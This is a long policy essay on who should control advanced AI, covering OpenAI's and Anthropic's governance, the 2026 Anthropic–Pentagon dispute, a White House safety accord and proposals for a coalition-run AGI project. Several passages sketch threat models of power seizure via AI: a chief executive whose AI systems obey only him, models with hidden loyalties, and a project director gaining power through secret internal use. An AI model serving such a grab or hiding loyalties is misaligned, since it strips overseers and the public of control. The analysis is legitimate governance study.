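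OpenAI's 2019 structure seemed to answer the email. A for-profit subsidiary could raise money from investors, whose returns were capped, but the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission. Shareholders had no power to remove the board, which could dismiss anyone at the company.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, after four of its six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) voted to remove him. Their statement accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave few details. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors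 who had removed him had agreed to leave. A law firm's review later found that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board in March 2024.

The directors acted within their legal rights, and no court ruled against them. They lost because nearly everyone whose cooperation they needed refused to give it. Some employees were loyal to Altman, and many were angry that the board would not explain itself. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of staff shares valued the company at about $86 billion. They behaved much like soldiers who refuse to obey a usurper, except that the charter had put the directors in charge.

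Anthropic's trust could run into the same trouble at the fourth step of the dispute above, because its formal powers would be of little use if the staff left with the chief executive. As AI takes over more of the research, a board might be able to replace a chief executive without fearing a walkout, which would make the charter more effective. Or a chief executive whose AI systems obeyed only him might ignore the board, and there would be no staff to resist him. The outcome would depend more on the model specification and on who controls access to the systems than on the share classes.

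### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would keep shares in it and do charitable work. The plan had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

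OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them, whereas Anthropic's trust chooses only four of seven. A safety committee of the foundation's board can also stop a release, even if OpenAI's executives disagree, without first replacing any directors.

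OpenAI's arrangement has weaknesses that Anthropic's lacks. The foundation's wealth depends on the company's share price, so delaying a profitable model would cost it money. The two boards also began with almost the same members, including Altman, so the foundation's board had little reason to overrule the company's. The exception was the chair of the safety committee, who sat only on the foundation's board.

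Musk had meanwhile sued OpenAI in early 2024, withdrawn the case and filed again in federal court that August, claiming that he had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars on the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit. He was also running a competitor, xAI, and in February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, but OpenAI's board turned the offer down. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion while the case continued, and OpenAI completed the restructuring seven months later.

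The two attorneys general won more from OpenAI than its former co-founder did. In American law, a donor who thinks a charity has abandoned its purpose usually struggles even to get a hearing, because enforcing that purpose is mainly the attorney general's job. The attorneys general could negotiate over OpenAI's whole structure, and they used that power to keep the nonprofit in charge. This is probably the best example so far of outsiders making an AI company keep a promise about control, and they needed government authority to do it.

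### Companies that one person controls

Some AI developers have much simpler arrangements. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Webull, and Musk has a dominant position at SpaceX, which develops AI as well as rockets. Zuckerberg would win the dispute over a release at every step, because he could replace any director who opposed him and Meta has no trust to elect others. Control like this is close to what Sutskever warned Musk about in 2017.

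One argument for founder control is that a founder whom nobody can dismiss is free to turn down money, and could delay a dangerous model even if investors complained. Founder control does not seem to hurt investors much either. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed slightly. But returns to investors are a poor measure of how a company treats everyone else. For years, shareholder activists raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings but lacked the votes to overcome the company's resistance. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter, according to The Straits Times.

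Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that seven people are better than one, since any four can restrain the other three, but how much better depends on how independent they are. The seven founders left OpenAI together and have stayed together since, and two of them are brother and sister. One of the siblings, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board and also sits on the nominations and governance committee, which Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve for independent directors. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", so the trust, which was meant to restrain the founders, has allowed one of them to hold that seat.

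### Whether a charter can bind the people who wrote it

All these structures face the objection that a charter works only as long as insiders respect it or a court enforces it. The people who would gain most from changing it are usually the best placed to do so, and they will be most tempted when the system is most powerful.

Anthropic has already loosened one such commitment. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recalls the safety policy that the company published in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion. The policy implied a temporary pause in training if the models became more capable than the safeguards could handle. A longtime critic reported that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, like Ulysses tied to the mast. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped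 the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company might only hand the lead to a less careful one. But people who relied on the original promise have learned that the company kept it only until doing so became a serious disadvantage.

A charter is harder to change than a policy, and Anthropic's replies to the objection have some force. The Class F and Class T shares pay nothing, so neither the trust nor Founder LLC profits directly from using its special vote to push for a release. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. The company warned investors that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission, which would make it harder for them to complain if it did. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary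 to be confident that models were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* prints the statement.)

Anthropic will be under considerable financial pressure, though. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. It has plenty of cash and could survive one delayed release, but with those commitments it needs its next few models to sell. The founders' pledges also describe their own character, whereas a charter should still work if they turn out to be different or somebody else replaces them.

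Courts are a weaker check than they seem. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets only shareholders sue to make a public benefit corporation weigh its public purpose. In a listed company, those who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A person harmed by a model cannot enforce the company's promise to benefit humanity, though they may have other claims. Moran mentions a coalition of advocacy groups that is suing Anthropic and other developers for allegedly building models they knew could cause catastrophic harm. Shareholders do sue over founders' power, and Legal 500 describes new Delaware cases against Cloudflare and Meta. But a company that dislikes Delaware's courts can try to reincorporate in another state, as others have done.

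Outside inspection would help more than another pledge. Anthropic has committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Mowshowitz expects it to do so even if its competitors don't. Evaluators who could see unreleased models might catch a hidden loyalty or a broken promise in time to act. But unless they can also stop a release, they will need someone with more power to listen to them.

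The case for the companies is therefore strongest for AI systems like today's, when a government can shut a model down in an evening and several rivals are close behind, so a bad decision by seven founders or five trustees can be corrected. The case weakens as a company approaches a system that could outmatch its rivals and make the state depend on it, because the police could not enforce a court order against the company. Before then, legislators could make the charters more binding. They could require companies to publish agreements like the trust's, forbid changes to the special shares without outside approval, and let a public official sue when a company abandons its stated purpose. These measures would leave the companies in control while a government guaranteed the terms.

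## The case for control by a national government

The public did not elect Anthropic's founders and cannot vote them out. Supporters of national control think this disqualifies them, and the leaders of any other company, from holding power over everyone else. An elected government already makes the law, commands the army and collects taxes, because voters have given it those powers for a limited term. If it misuses AI, voters can choose another government at the next election. No arrangement of share classes gives the public a comparable power. The argument works only for governments that hold real elections, so China's leaders cannot use it. It also doesn't justify power over people in other countries, because American voters cannot authorise anyone to rule Indians or Germans. This is one reason some people prefer a coalition of democracies.

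A government may also be better at protecting the technology from foreign spies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the think tank RAND, concluded that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to withstand the most capable state hackers. But government secrecy has failed before. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed details of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union while working at the heavily guarded laboratory at Los Alamos.

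The most practical argument is that the state will intervene anyway once the danger is obvious, so it should do so under rules written in advance. Events in 2026 support this. In February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened in a single meeting to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. In June, the US government suspended two Anthropic models without giving the company specific details of its concern. Neither episode involved a law that Congress had written for AI. Such a law would let companies know what to expect and set limits on what officials could do.

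### Five degrees of state control

The state can take more or less control, and each step transfers something different.

**Reporting and audits** require a company to tell officials what it is building and let somebody check, but the company still makes every decision. Developers find this easy to accept. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed President Trump's June order on the review of frontier models, the most capable ones. The government has not always been open in return. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described an August meeting at the White House about how the government would handle such models, under a framework it had not published.

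**Licensing** lets the state stop a model's release, but not direct what the company builds instead. Anthropic is promoting a draft bill that would let regulators block models that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, according to the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). Ackerman calls this permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a product does not excuse harm done by a permitted one. But he has a point that a company is helping to draft the rule for when the state may overrule it.

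**A state shareholding** gives the state part of the profits and whatever votes come with its shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company. Senior Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks with developers about acquiring shares or sharing profits, according to policy analyst Adam Thierer's essay *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026).

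Owning half the shares might give the state little control. At Anthropic, the founders could still outvote the state, and the trust would still choose most of the directors. To get more control for the state, Congress would have to change the company's charter or create a special share. The government obtained such a share, called a "golden share", in US Steel in 2025, and it lets the president veto certain decisions. A large shareholding would also let the Treasury profit from higher sales, which could make officials slower to stop a profitable model.

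**Compulsion under emergency law** lets the state use a system that a company still owns. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. Lawyers disagree about whether the act could force a developer to supply a product it does not offer, such as a model without its usual restrictions. In practice, a government can order a company to run a model but would need willing engineers to retrain it.

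**Nationalisation** gives the state ownership or direct command of the developer. The state would hold the model's weights, write the specification, employ the staff and answer for whatever went wrong. Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, raised the idea in September. He also wanted irresponsible AI builders to face civil and criminal liability. Mint reports in one sentence that he called for nationalisation and in another that he said only that it may be necessary. Palantir sells software to the military, so Karp would be unlikely to lose his company under such a policy and might gain business from it.

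Ackerman goes further than Karp. He considers AI a question of sovereignty, calls it a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, and wants the state to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying for them. That would probably not survive in court. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Congress could supply that authority, but the Fifth Amendment would still require fair payment, and Anthropic alone was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price in November, by the figures in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

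Thierer rejects both outright ownership and what he calls "soft" nationalisation, which includes shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. He argues that nobody knows in advance which products and business models will work, and that companies find out by competing. A government that owned part of the industry would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and would do so for political reasons. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations. His warning about political favour is persuasive, given Altman's complaint in June that officials were already picking OpenAI's customers. His argument from competition is weaker if one company gets so far ahead that it has no competitors left.

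### A single national project

Before 2026, people who wanted the state to take charge often proposed a new Manhattan Project, modelled on the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

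A single government project would be easier to secure, because the state would have one set of buildings to guard and one staff to vet. American developers would no longer be racing one another, so a team that wanted six more months of testing would not lose customers to a less careful rival. Voters could also remove the person responsible for the result.

The race with other countries might get worse, however. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that if the United States tried to build a weapon that could dominate rival states, those states would threaten to sabotage the project and might carry out the threat. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), researchers at Forethought questioned whether a single project would even be more secure, since it could spend more on defence but would also be a more tempting target.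 They tentatively opposed centralising, mainly because it would concentrate power.

Elected politicians may also have less say over such a project than its supporters expect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed to Congress's weak oversight of the original Manhattan Project. The army hid the cost in its budget, and only a few congressional leaders knew what the money was for. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, agreed in 1943 not to look into one of the project's plants. He received a full briefing only in April 1945, after he became president. Congress now has intelligence committees that can examine secret programmes, so a modern project would probably face more scrutiny. But those committees rely on what officials tell them, and few of their members understand the technology.

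The case for national control relies on elections, but control of the best AI could help a government avoid losing them. Without cancelling a vote, an incumbent could use AI systems to read the messages of every opposition organiser, write different propaganda for each voter, and search rivals' records for something to prosecute. Governments have tried all of these before, but with staff who could refuse or talk to journalists. An elected leader could also do this with a private company's help, but under a single national project the leader would not need a company's consent.

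### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Domestic surveillance was one of two subjects in the year's main dispute over who sets the limits on military AI. Most of the facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out what neither side disputes.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's version had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the Pentagon was using the model.

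In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon.

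On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no other supplier had ever raised them or would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

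Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said he could not "in good conscience" give the access it wanted. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote that decisions about how to fight belonged to the commander-in-chief. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

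The government relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In March, Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction (text posted on LessWrong as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). On 27 August she ruled for it on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three measures she was reviewing. The memorandum relied largely on the claim that Anthropic kept a back door into deployed models, which the government later abandoned. Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately afterwards, despite having portrayed it as a saboteur.

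The government won the other case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's suppliers during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, and did not require proof of malice.

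On that reasoning, almost any AI supplier could be a risk, since every developer trains its own models. Anthropic made a similar complaint on 13 October, when it asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. It said the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreigners to cover any government contractor. The request was still pending on 18 November, when the administration urged the court to reject it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). He said Anthropic refused to let the military use its software for battlefield management or weapons development, a much broader refusal than the two restrictions in Lin's account.

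The Pentagon has a good argument, though its own conduct obscured it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but an army cannot base its plans on an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Suppose a commander builds an air-defence system around a model and then learns that the supplier objects to how the system chooses targets. The supplier is unelected, and soldiers might die during the legal dispute.

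That argument justifies buying from another supplier, but not punishing Anthropic, particularly when other vendors were available and the company could not switch the model off. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move its work off Claude. The question would be harder if only one developer had a system good enough to defend the country, because the government could not buy elsewhere and that developer's terms of service would amount to national defence policy.

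An elected president's approval also doesn't settle which uses are lawful. If Congress has never considered a kind of surveillance, the executive's own lawyers first decide whether the law permits it. Congress would have been the best body to set both of the disputed limits, because it is elected and does not command the army. It could have banned or permitted autonomous killing and mass surveillance for every supplier at once. Until Congress legislates, a company's refusal is a poor substitute for a law, but it can make the government explain in public what it wants to do, and a nationalised developer would be much less able to refuse.

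### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is simply the administration's new name for artificial intelligence, which a presidential order of the same day told federal agencies to adopt.) As set out in Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), the companies promised four things:

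1. controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models break into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

These measures are sensible, but they give the state almost no power. The auditors report to each company's board, and the accord gives officials no right to see the results, inspect a model or delay a release. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord falls slightly short of the first of the five degrees above.

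The promises could still gain some legal force. Londono (2026) observes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the commitment leaves the government's role undefined, but that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company for breaking its promises. Arnold & Porter add that the securities regulator could act if a listed company misled investors about its commitments, which now matters to Anthropic. The signatories also accepted that it may make sense to turn the measures into law "over time".

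Trump then set up a body to deal with the companies, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports a promise that it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that its leaders warned companies to notify the government of incidents without delay. But at its first meeting the Force discussed no new laws or rules, and agreed only to commission a report from the president's science advisers on the risks of AI, including "model control and accountability".

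Emil Michael, one of the force's vice chairs, is building the system through which companies will report breaches, jailbreaks and other failures. Anthropic is thus supposed to report its failures to the official whose memorandum called it a security risk. Other companies watched that dispute and may hesitate to volunteer reports of their own failures. A reporting system works only if companies trust officials not to use their reports against them in unrelated disputes, so companies would probably tell an independent agency more than they will tell the Pentagon.

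On 3 December members of the force met the signatories and agreed the first deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and the board committees will aim to meet by then. The accord gives the government no way to make a company meet these dates. To do that, the president would have to ask Congress for a law or use the emergency powers that his administration threatened to use in February.

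## The case for control by a coalition of democracies

In June, the US government cut foreign nationals off from two of Anthropic's models. The order covered Canadians and Germans as well as Russians, none of whom could vote against the president responsible for it. If one government controlled an AI system far ahead of all others, even its closest allies would have to trust that country's voters and courts to restrain their government. Supporters of joint control want several elected governments to share authority over one project, so that each can stop the others from using it to set up a dictatorship.

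The best argument for a coalition is that a leader who wanted to abuse the shared project would face opposition from people he cannot dismiss. An American president might fill the Pentagon with loyalists, but he could not appoint Canada's judges or replace the Dutch prime minister. Forethought argues that if one member government became authoritarian, the others could still oppose it. Each member would also have reason to insist on strict rules from the start, because it would fear losing its independence to the others.

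A coalition might also be able to slow down more safely. If its members pooled their money, chips and researchers and stopped racing one another, they could build a longer lead than any one of them has today, and then use some of it to pause for a few months while researchers tested a dangerous system.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made part of this case in an interview broadcast on 13 September (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Asked whether he would give the technology up to the government, he answered, "To the right combination of governments." He worried that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. But he quickly retreated from handing it over and spoke of "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, which he thought would take years to arrange. He has written that very powerful AI could arrive as soon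 as next year, so by his own estimates joint governance might come too late.

### Nine founders

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, describes how such a project could work. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, a higher bar than most writers set. He published the plan as unfinished work and expected many details to be wrong.

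The project would have nine founding states. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share secret intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the semiconductor industry. The founders would pay one or more existing companies to build AGI, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies could otherwise afford. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

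Under the draft treaty, members would agree not to train models outside the project using more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP). Anyone who wanted to exceed this limit would need the project's permission and would have to let inspectors confirm that the model was not learning to automate AI research.

States outside the project that kept to the limit and did not attack its members would be "in good standing". They would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. All other outside states would lose AI-related trade.

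| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing (half split equally, half by population) | 10% | Unclear |
| Other states, companies and individuals, who buy in stages | 23% | States only |

MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he doubts it would join for less. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the underlying bargain, in which the United States runs the project day to day and other countries get a real say over only a few decisions. Whether this counts as joint control depends on how those decisions are made.

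### Who could outvote whom

Routine decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. The other holders have at most 48% between them and cannot pass anything it opposes.

Major decisions include which company builds the AGI, what limits apply to its model specification, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and who is in good standing. In MacAskill's summary, these decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

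On votes alone, the United States is 14.7 percentage points short of the two thirds needed for a decision. With all eight allies it reaches 67%, which is barely enough. Even if China joined, bought the entire 23% available for purchase, and won over every country in good standing, its side would hold only 33%, and the nine founders could outvote it.

The eight allies could not block a decision with their votes alone either. The United States would need fewer than five of the 23 points on sale to win a vote if all the countries in good standing sided with it. The allies' protection comes from the founders' rule, which lets any four of them stop a major decision by refusing.

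That protection could be considerable. Suppose the leader of each founding country independently has a 1 in 10 chance of wanting to rule permanently. The chance that at least six of the nine want to is then about 1 in 16,000. The true figure would be much higher, because authoritarian movements spread across borders and a large country can bribe or threaten small ones, and the rule would not restrain leaders who disobeyed it.

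The allies would depend on the founders' rule even more than this suggests, because companies can buy equity but cannot vote with it. If companies bought the whole 23% and non-voting equity did not count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to pass the votes test by itself.

| Equity that counts | US share of votes | Could the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
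| All 100 points | 52% | No |
| All except the 23 points for sale | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' 67 points | 77.6% | Yes |

States would have to buy only slightly more than one of the 23 points to bring the United States back below two thirds of the votes. But the project would sell this equity in stages, so if unsold shares did not count, the United States could have two thirds from the first day, when the members would be choosing a company and agreeing on the first limits to the specification. The last row of the table would apply if the 10% for countries in good standing also carried no votes. This reading is plausible because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many countries in good standing would not be members.

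In all these cases, only the founders' rule would constrain the United States, and the draft treaty omits it. The draft requires only two thirds of the votes for a major decision, and it doesn't specify whether non-voting equity counts. Since amending the treaty is itself a major decision, the United States could, on one reading, rewrite the whole agreement without any other member's consent.

This is almost certainly an oversight in a plain-English sketch, and one sentence would fix it. The allies should insist on that sentence and on counting votes out of a fixed total of 100. They should also ask what "deploy" means. If it covers only release to customers, the United States alone could decide, as a routine matter, to use a new system inside the project for research or to advise officials. Forethought's fictional project director comes to power through secret internal use.

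### Why the arrangement would be temporary

The draft treaty is explicitly interim. Members would have to agree on definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when the project had reached AGI.

The coalition's control would have a time limit because nobody knows how to govern a world with superintelligence, and people would probably do it better after living with AGI for a while and using it to help them think. The founders would also find it easier to sign an agreement that didn't bind them forever. Intelsat began under interim agreements and replaced them nine years later.

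But a deadline helps only if the weaker parties still have something to bargain with when it arrives. In an intelligence explosion, the project might within five years be able to design its own chips and no longer need Dutch machines or Korean memory. The draft also doesn't provide for a failure to agree. If the interim rules stayed in force, the United States, with 52% of the votes, would gain by letting the talks fail. A safer treaty would end the American majority automatically at the deadline, which would give the United States a reason to negotiate.

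Each country's share of the votes would be fixed rather than tied to its population, because it could become easy for a country to increase its population. Forethought imagines a country that creates digital citizens, or uses artificial wombs and robot carers to raise children in huge numbers. Under one person, one vote, the country that grew fastest could take over the project. One vote per country would favour small countries, around 100 of which would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixed weights avoid both problems, but Forethought concedes that they could become very unfair as populations changed, which is another reason to renegotiate them.

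Forethought has also considered leaving most of the design until later. Under its proposal for a convention to govern the intelligence explosion, the United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month once a panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, decided that AI had crossed a defined threshold. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to the convention, which would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once armies no longer need soldiers.

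The clever part of the proposal is its timing, which requires a threshold late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously and early enough for other countries' threats to matter. The United States could probably pause for a month without losing its lead, since Chinese models have trailed American ones by at least four months. But a month is very short for writing treaties, and the US Senate would still have to approve them by a two-thirds majority. Once the pause ended, the United States might also be strong enough to ignore whatever it had signed. The convention makes most sense as a deadline for drafts that governments have already prepared.

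### A project open to every state

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly one in eleven of the world's population. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and would hold 52% of the equity. MacAskill accepts that this arrangement underrepresents most of humanity in a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a copy of the plan on a discussion forum. He defends it as possibly the best the United States would agree to.

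Forethought also argues, more controversially, that most of the benefit comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from a single ruler to a hundred million represented people is a hundred-million-fold increase, while adding the rest of humanity to the coalition multiplies its population by only about eleven. This is a reasonable way to think about the variety of values among those in charge, but a poor way to think about who has a right to vote, because the more than seven billion people left out would live with the results just as much as everyone else.

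Forethought adds that including everyone might make authoritarian rule more likely. It cites a survey across 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a coalition. Still, approval from nearly a third of respondents gives little reason for confidence in the coalition's own voters.

A project led by the United Nations would have a better claim to act for humanity, and it could include China from the beginning. But it might achieve nothing, since the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom would each have a veto if it answered to the Security Council. The United States would also have to give up a great deal of power to join. If it refused and built AGI alone, the push for a global project would have led to the least representative result.

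People who want to model the coalition on a scientific institution often suggest CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote and researchers publish their results. CERN can be this open because its measurements don't give any country a military advantage. If a laboratory published the weights of an AGI, anyone could use them, including people who wanted to build weapons. A version of CERN for AI safety research would be much easier to run, but it wouldn't change who controls the most powerful systems.

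The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be far more restrictive, because it would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. According to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), the aim is to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally while holding back "godlike" systems until experts and policymakers are confident that developers can build them safely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists MAGIC alongside a milder option, the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* from the Canadian think tank CIGI, which calls for the world's governments to share AI's benefits, manage its risks and make decisions that people everywhere can accept as legitimate. In a framework convention, states usually agree on broad aims first and leave binding details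 to later agreements. This allows many states to sign but leaves the hardest questions open.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) opposes any joint project to build superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) predicts that building it with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, and describes a draft agreement under which states would prevent its creation. If MIRI is right about the danger, sharing control among several governments would do little to reduce it.

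### Would the coalition hold together?

The most obvious risk to the coalition is that the United States takes over. Half the data centres would be in the United States, and American troops could quickly enter them. To prevent this, MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of all the founding states access to kill switches for the data centres, and encrypting and dividing the weights so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine founders agreed. He admits that the United States might not accept the kill switches. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, suggested a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those, but the United States would still have its half if the allies destroyed theirs.

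The draft treaty contains neither safeguard. It also has no withdrawal clause, so it sets no rule for what a country must give back if it leaves with a copy of the technology.

The allies' other protection is that the United States needs them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. MacAskill lists threats that allied governments could make, including withholding such equipment, selling it to China, or building a rival system together, as European countries did with Airbus. These threats would be strongest before AGI exists, since machines that ASML has already delivered would keep working for some time. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, as a founder to make it easier for China to join, but this gives the founders less leverage.

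The drawback of the founders' rule is that it can cause deadlock. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada have about 90 million people between them and could together block any major decision. Deadlock over whether to deploy a new model may not be bad, since it only delays the model. It would be much worse if the coalition could not agree on how to respond to a hostile state that was about to deploy something dangerous. Shared kill switches have a similar drawback if each leader can use one alone, because a government could threaten to shut the project down over an unrelated dispute, such as one about fish or steel.

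Nine governments would also be slower than one. MacAskill lists bureaucracy among his main worries, since a slow project could fall behind its competitors or handle a dangerous system incompetently. Secrets would be harder to keep too, because a spy would need to get past only the weakest of nine countries' vetting. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with a British team.

China might see the coalition as more threatening than a purely American project, because it would include most of China's rivals and restrict China's trade unless China stopped training frontier models. Forethought expects that states that feared a world government run by others might steal model weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack data centres. It proposes offering outsiders large benefits and a credible promise to respect their sovereignty. The benefits are easy to provide, but the promise is harder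 to make credible, because China would have to believe it just as the coalition was becoming strong enough to break it.

MacAskill has become more hesitant about the project since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend. If both are true, there is less need for a monopoly on AGI, and it would be strange to create one and risk somebody capturing it.

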